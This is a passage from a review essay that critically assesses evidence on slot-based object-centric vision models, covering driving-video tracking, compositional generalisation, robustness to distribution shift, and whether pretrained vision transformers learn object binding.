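This gives users a simple way to choose how to divide a scene, which is sensible because no single division is correct. But the only evidence is a few examples, with no score. Besides selecting parts or wholes, the hints also give the model the number of objects and their rough positions. If SAVi lacked only the right level of grouping, it should still find sensible parts or clusters of objects without hints. The ARI of 0.476 doesn't show whether it does, because legitimate alternative divisions lower the score, as do meaningless ones.

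In another experiment, Kipf and colleagues gave SAVi hints for only one object per training video and started the other slots at random. The model didn't learn to connect the hint with its object. Hints for up to six objects worked better. The relevant MOVi++ result for whether networks can discover objects on their own is therefore 0.476, since 0.820 measures something closer to tracking.

### SAVi++ on driving video

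Flow is a poor guide to objects that don't move, such as parked cars, and when the camera moves, everything in the picture has flow. In *SAVi++*, Elsayed, Mahendran and colleagues (2022) therefore trained the model to predict depth, the distance from the camera to each point. They also gave it a larger image encoder and randomly cropped the training videos to vary them. Greff worked on the baselines and advised throughout.

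Newer MOVi datasets show why this was necessary. MOVi-D has 10 to 20 objects at rest and only one to three in motion, and MOVi-E adds a moving camera. Even when given the first-frame bounding boxes as hints, SAVi had an mIoU of only 0.227 on MOVi-D and 0.307 on MOVi-E. Copying those boxes to all later frames did better, at 0.428 and 0.329. SAVi++ reached 0.483 and 0.471. Depth was especially important on MOVi-E, where SAVi++ worked well without predicting flow.

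The real footage comes from Waymo Open, a collection of videos filmed from cars. The cars also carry LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances at scattered points, and Elsayed and colleagues used these distances as the depth target. Since the data has no masks, they trained a small network to predict a bounding box from each slot and measured its overlap with the labelled box. All models except the supervised one learned their slots without labels, but SAVi and SAVi++ received the true boxes in the first frame.

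| Method | Overlap of boxes (mIoU) | Error in position of centre |
|---|---|---|
| SAVi, trained on depth | 0.103 | 24.7% |
| Copying the first boxes | 0.443 | 5.0% |
| SAVi++ | 0.497 | 4.4% |
| SAVi++, higher resolution | 0.519 | 3.9% |
| Supervised model | 0.676 | 1.1% |

SAVi++ is a huge improvement on SAVi but only a modest one on copying the boxes. At the standard resolution, it closes less than a quarter of the gap between copying and the supervised model. The test clips have ten frames and last about two seconds, and many objects hardly move across the picture in that time.

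SAVi++ can also run without boxes, and Elsayed and colleagues call the resulting divisions of the scene promising. Its average error in position without boxes was 6.9%, against 7.4% for SIMONe, an earlier video model that they had also trained on depth, a difference within the margin of error. SAVi++ shows that slots can follow real cars and pedestrians without being trained on masks, but its best results depend on a laser scanner and on somebody marking the objects first. Elsayed and colleagues also point out that traffic footage is more regular than most video, and that SAVi++ has no way to return an object to its old slot when it reappears.

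### Moving Off-the-Grid

Two years later, several of the same researchers tried doing without object slots. *Moving Off-the-Grid* (2024) says that object-based representations either need detailed supervision or have difficulty with varied real-world video, and it cites SAVi and SAVi++ for the second problem. Greff is tenth of the 16 authors, and van Steenkiste, Zoran and Kipf are marked as equal contributors, so Greff's part was probably smaller.

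Most video networks describe a frame with tokens, vectors that each belong to a fixed patch of the image. When a cup moves across the picture, its description has to pass from one token to the next. Moving Off-the-Grid uses 1,024 tokens with no fixed position. As in SAVi, one network predicts the tokens' next state and another corrects it using the new frame, but the model is trained to predict the colours of the next frame. On real videos of people, individual tokens followed moving parts of the scene.

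To test Moving Off-the-Grid's tokens, van Steenkiste and colleagues trained the model on MOVi-E, froze it, and trained a second network to track boxes from its tokens. On Waymo, which neither network had seen, the overlap between predicted and true boxes was 0.730. A network of the same capacity with fixed tokens scored 0.625. VideoMAE v2, a pretrained video model, scored 0.708 with about a billion parameters, compared with fewer than 35 million for Moving Off-the-Grid.

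When they trained the model on Waymo itself, in the same set-up as SAVi++, it scored 0.667, close to the supervised model's 0.676 and far above SAVi++'s 0.497. Part of the gain over SAVi++ may come from the network that reads out the boxes, which is much more elaborate than the one Elsayed and colleagues used.

These tokens address a different problem from Greff's. A large object spreads over many tokens, and nothing in the representation marks which of them belong together. The network that reads out the boxes has to learn this grouping from labelled boxes.

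### Slots on pretrained features

Other groups kept the slots but trained their models to reconstruct the features of a network such as DINOv2 instead of pixels. That network has already learned from a very large number of unlabelled images, and its features depend less on exact colours and textures than pixels do, which makes them a better basis for grouping. VideoSAUR, one of these models, needs neither laser scanner data nor bounding boxes.

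Keeping each object in the same slot from one frame to the next is still difficult. In *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (2024), Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues present SlotContrast, which adds a loss that is lower when each slot resembles its own state in the previous frame and differs from all other slots. They compare the model with SAVi, VideoSAUR and STEVE, another slot model, on MOVi-C, MOVi-E and YouTube-VIS, a set of real YouTube clips.

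A recent result gives an idea of how hard YouTube-VIS is. *TrackTok* (Pham, Wewer and colleagues, 2026) compresses videos into a small number of tokens by clustering the features of a pretrained video network. With 28 tokens, a number chosen to match slot models, its ARI was 0.213 within single frames and 0.167 over whole clips. Two other compression methods scored about 0.03 over whole clips. TrackTok's tokens therefore follow objects much better than the tokens of those two methods, but 0.167 is still low. The comparison did not include any slot models.

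The TrackTok paper criticises slot models for reconstructing video poorly because each slot has to squeeze its object into a small vector, but it states this as a known weakness and doesn't test it. Its own results suggest that some loss of detail is acceptable. With 128 tokens, TrackTok reconstructed existing videos much worse than a version without pretrained features or clustering (a Fréchet video distance of 66 against 15, where lower is better), but a generator trained on its tokens produced much better new videos (126 against 555). Clustering itself made reconstruction slightly worse and generation better, although the benefit for generation had vanished at 256 tokens. Grouping by object seems to help most when the video has to be described with few tokens.

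Large segmentation models such as Segment Anything (2023) take the opposite approach and learn from a vast number of masks. The SAVi and SAVi++ papers predate Segment Anything, so they don't compare against it. The closest available comparison is with the supervised model on Waymo, which leads 0.676 to 0.497. That model is small, so the gap to the best supervised systems is probably larger. Slots are hard to recommend to someone who only needs masks of ordinary objects. A stronger reason to use them is that they give another network a compact description of each object.

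*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tests that use. Its model takes slots from a frozen VideoSAUR encoder and predicts their future states without producing pixels. In training, it also has to fill in the past states of some objects, given only their first state and the states of the other objects. This forces it to learn how objects affect one another.

They applied it to Push-T, a task in which an agent plans how to push an object to a goal. A model that predicts the features of image patches succeeded in 91.3% of trials. Replacing the patches with slots lowered this to 60.7%, a better prediction method raised it to 76.0%, and hiding objects during training raised it to 88.7%. The final model used about 1% as many input numbers as the patch model and planned 50 attempts in 673 seconds instead of 5,763. Nam and colleagues say the quality of the slot encoder limits performance,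 and their tests use synthetic scenes, which are much easier to divide into objects than real footage.

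## Do separate object representations make networks generalise better?

Planning in Push-T took much less computation with slots, but Greff's main argument for them is that they should help networks generalise. He expects a model with slots to handle more objects than it saw in training, to handle new combinations of familiar features, and to keep working under distribution shift, each of which needs separate evidence. In their 2020 paper, Greff and colleagues also make the stronger claim that networks without slots don't learn to process symbols "simply as a byproduct of learning".

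### More objects than in training

The clearest measurement comes from Neural EM. Greff and his coauthors trained it with two slots on videos of two moving handwritten digits, then tested it with three digits and three slots without further training. The AMI fell from 0.819 to 0.729. For another version, trained in stages on 20, then 500, then 50,000 different digits, it fell from 0.917 to 0.838. Removing the movement lowered the scores more than adding a digit did, to 0.619 for the first version and 0.772 for the second.

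IODINE was trained with seven slots on scenes of three to six objects. With extra slots, it could separate up to nine objects, and Greff reports that the ARI dropped only a little. This depends on having enough slots during training. Versions trained with three or five slots learned to put several objects into one slot, and adding slots afterwards did not correct this.

Because the slots share their weights, generalising to scenes with more objects is fairly easy. The main new difficulty is that objects overlap more in crowded scenes. A network that describes the whole scene in one vector lacks this advantage, but it may do better than we would expect. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, found that extra objects in CLEVR lowered the ARI of slot models only slightly. Variational autoencoders without slots also coped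 relatively well, though not nearly as well as some of the slot models.

### New combinations

To test whether IODINE could handle new combinations of features, Greff trained it on CLEVR scenes without green spheres. The model then correctly represented a green sphere in a scene with more objects than any in its training data.

The evidence for this is one example image. Greff gives no score over a test set and no comparison with a network without slots. The test was also mild. CLEVR has eight colours and three shapes, so leaving out green spheres removes only one of 24 colour-shape pairs.

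"New combination" can also refer to whole objects. A model may have seen red squares and blue triangles, but never both in the same picture. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, proved that a slot model will handle such pictures if four conditions hold:

- Each pixel depends on at most one object, and the parts of an object share information. This is close to Greff's own definition of an object.
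- The training images show every object in every state it can take, though not in every combination with the others. The combinations they do show must form a convex set, so that any mixture of two of them is also included.
- The decoder draws a separate picture for each slot and adds the pictures up. On the training images, each pixel must also depend on only one slot.
- The encoder recovers the right slots from every picture the decoder can draw, including new combinations.

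In symbols, the decoder $\hat f$ has to be a sum over slots, and the encoder $\hat g$ has to bring a consistency loss down to zero:

$$\hat f(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\varphi_k(z_k),\qquad L_{\text{cons}}=\mathbb{E}_{z'}\big\|\hat g(\hat f(z'))-z'\big\|^2,$$

where $\varphi_k$ draws the picture for slot $k$, and $z'$ is a new combination of slots taken from different training images.

Suppose that a square and a triangle always appear at about the same height in training. The decoder still learns to draw each shape at every height. Since it only adds the two pictures together, it can also draw a high square with a low triangle. The encoder has to recover the slots from the picture, but it hasn't been trained on such a picture, so it isn't guaranteed to find the right ones. The consistency loss fixes this by creating the missing examples. It takes the square's slot from one image and the triangle's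 from another, has the decoder draw them together, and trains the encoder to recover both.

The theorem doesn't cover Greff's green sphere, because it requires training images that show every object in every state, including green spheres.

The usual slot models don't meet the conditions either. IODINE and Slot Attention use a softmax to produce their masks, so changing one slot changes the masks of the others. This lets a near object hide a far one, but it breaks the rule that the decoder only adds pictures together. Their ordinary training also does nothing to make the encoder recover new combinations. Any scene with overlapping objects also breaks the first condition.

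The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that breaks them may still generalise. Wiedemer and colleagues tested this with Slot Attention on pictures of two flat shapes that never overlap. They linked the properties of the two shapes in training and then tested other combinations. The table shows how well another network could predict each object's properties from its slot and how well the model reproduced the picture, both measured by R², where 1 is perfect. All versions scored 0.99 on familiar combinations.

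| Version of Slot Attention | Object properties, new combinations | Picture, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Decoder that adds pictures up | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Same, with consistency loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Same, with fixed instead of random starting slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Standard Slot Attention generalises fairly well here, but far from perfectly. Changing the decoder alone made less difference than the variation between runs. Most of the improvement in the object properties came with the consistency loss, a way of generating extra training data. This method still depends on slots, because the model can only swap one object for another if it represents them separately. In complex scenes, though, random swaps can produce implausible pictures, such as one with two backgrounds.

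Researchers have only recently tested thoroughly how well networks handle new combinations of features, like those in Greff's example. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) defined each object by a combination of properties such as shape, size and material. They kept 20% of the combinations for testing and trained on 80% (easy), 40% (medium) or 20% (hard). For Super-CLEVR, which has many more properties, they trained on 10%, 5% or 1%.

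They compared DINOv2 with DINOSAURv2. DINOv2 describes each of these images with 256 vectors, one for each patch, and DINOSAURv2 condenses those vectors into seven slots. Another network then used each representation to answer questions about the images. The table shows its percentage of correct answers on unseen combinations, for a small version with two layers and a larger one with five.

| Images | Small network, patches | Small network, slots | Larger network, patches | Larger network, slots |
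|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 |
| Super-CLEVR, medium | 57.0 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 60.8 |
| Super-CLEVR, hard | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 |
| MOVi-C, easy | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| MOVi-C, medium | 53.6 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 55.6 |
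| MOVi-C, hard | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots work better than patches in the harder settings. This is true for the small network, but with the larger one slots lead by at most 0.4 points on the hard sets, which is practically a tie. On the easy sets, the larger network did better with patches.

The case for slots is stronger on efficiency. On the easy Super-CLEVR set, the network using patches needed 1.5 times the computation to match the one using slots, and three times as much to beat it by 3.5 points. On the easy MOVi-C set, patches beat slots only when the larger network was trained on all 40,000 images.

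Having fewer vectors doesn't by itself explain the advantage. When Kapl and colleagues used a learned attention layer to reduce DINOv2's output to seven vectors, the small network did worse on all nine sets than it did with slots. However, DINOSAURv2 had an extra round of training on each set of images before the questions began, which DINOv2 did not. The comparison of computation covers only the network that answers the questions, so it leaves out that training.

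The most interesting result for Greff's theory came when Kapl and colleagues gave the question-answering network the true properties of every visible object, instead of either model's representations. On CLEVRTex, it answered almost all questions about unseen combinations correctly after the easy training set, but struggled to reach 80% after the hard one. So even perfect object representations don't guarantee compositional generalisation. The network that uses them also has to learn rules that carry over to new objects. This is part of what Greff calls composition, which his models don't address.

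### Distribution shift

Dittadi and colleagues ran the broadest test of robustness. Greff was not involved, but Locatello, who co-developed Slot Attention, was. The team tested four slot models: Slot Attention, MONet, GENESIS (which, like MONet, finds objects one after another) and SPACE (which puts boxes around foreground objects). They did not include IODINE. They trained each model ten times on each of five sets of synthetic images, and trained 50 variational autoencoders for comparison, for a total of 250 networks.

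They then altered the test images. In some, they gave a single object a new colour or the texture of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, or, in one dataset, added a triangle, a shape the models had never seen. In others, they changed the whole scene by covering part of it with a grey square, cropping it to the central two-thirds and enlarging the result, or using more objects than in training. Besides the ARI, they measured how well small networks could predict each object's properties from its slot.

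When one object changed, the models still separated the objects well. A new colour or shape usually did not affect the ARI, although Slot Attention did worse with new colours on one dataset. The new texture sometimes lowered the score moderately. The small networks predicted the properties of the unchanged objects about as well as before, as we would expect if each slot carries information about only one object.

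The small networks often did much worse on the changed object. Dittadi and colleagues didn't have them predict the colour or material of a recoloured or retextured object, so the errors were in its other properties, such as shape and size. Slots thus keep objects apart better than they keep the features of one object apart. This is also a problem for handling new combinations, because a model can recombine colour and shape freely only if changing one leaves the other intact. Retraining the small networks on the altered images brought no clear improvement, which suggests that the slots had lost the information.

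Changes to the whole scene had mixed effects. The grey square barely affected the ARI, but cropping often lowered it considerably, perhaps because cropping changes the size of every object at once. In many cases, properties became much harder to read from the slots, and retraining helped only a little.

These results show that slot models withstand some shifts, but not that they withstand them better than other networks do. The variational autoencoders often did little better than guessing, so Dittadi and colleagues could not draw a firm conclusion about how much the shifts hurt these models. All the images were also synthetic. Kapl and colleagues cite several studies in which slot models that worked on simple scenes did much worse on complex textures, corrupted images or real photographs.

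Greff also helped lead the project behind *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), which matches vision networks to human judgements of similarity. Lampinen and Greff write in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025) that this can make models more robust. But matching similarity judgements is a different kind of human-like vision from keeping the features of separate objects apart.

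### Do ordinary networks learn binding anyway?

Greff and colleagues based their 2020 claim on image classifiers that relied on texture and on language models that had trouble applying rules for verb tenses and embedded clauses to new sentences. The language example is less convincing now, because current language models have no slots but can write working programs and mathematical proofs, which is hard to do without processing symbols.

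There is also direct evidence of binding in vision networks. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, studied vision transformers, which describe an image with one vector per patch and use attention to exchange information between patches. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from two of these vectors, $x$ and $y$, whether the patches belong to the same object:

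$$P(\text{same object})=\sigma\big(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\,y+b\big),$$

where $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe was right 90.2% of the time for the large version of DINOv2. Always answering "different" would give 72.6%, so the probe gets nearly two-thirds of the way from there to a perfect score. It also did better than a probe that compares only the class of the two patches, so the network distinguishes, to some extent, between two objects of the same kind.

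The network also seems to use this information. When Li and colleagues removed it from the vectors, the network did worse on later tasks and on its original training objective.

How a network was trained makes a large difference. The probe reached 84.2% on a transformer trained with image labels and 82.9% on CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, but only 76.3% on MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches from the visible ones. MAE has the weakest binding signal in this group even though its training most directly rewards mutual predictability. This fits poorly with Greff's account of objects. Perhaps MAE can fill in most patches from nearby texture without grouping them into objects.

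The probe needs human-drawn masks to train on, whereas a slot model groups without them. The signal also has a systematic weakness that the 90.2% figure doesn't show. Singal (2026) found in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* that the signal fades as two patches of the same object get further apart, then levels off above zero. It is weaker for large objects, and it separates two objects of the same class less reliably than objects of different classes. The pattern held for both DINO and CLIP. These networks seem to have learned something closer to the Gestalt law of proximity than to a full notion of an object, as the autoencoder in Reconstruction Clustering did.

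Errors in models that combine vision with language support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues mention image generators that, when asked for a dog and a cat with different accessories, give both accessories to both animals. They also mention vision-language models that have difficulty telling apart several objects with overlapping features. Kapl and colleagues cite studies of similar failures from 2024 and 2025. The problem therefore persisted after the networks of 2020, but these studies tested older models than today's, so we can't infer from them how often the newest ones make such mistakes.

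The 2020 claim is therefore no longer true of all networks without slots. Li and colleagues also describe earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that language models use a kind of tag to link a person with a fact, such as Alice with living in Shanghai. Researchers can edit the tag to give the fact to somebody else. This tagging is close to the mechanism that Greff and colleagues said was missing.

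A defender of the 2020 paper could reply that transformers aren't ordinary networks, because Greff and colleagues blamed binding failures on fixed routes for information, and attention lets the route depend on the input. They also listed attention among the special mechanisms that had already shown promise. This reply has some merit, and it would mean that the success of transformers supports their diagnosis. But MAE is also a transformer, so attention alone doesn't produce strong binding, and much depends on what the network is trained to do.
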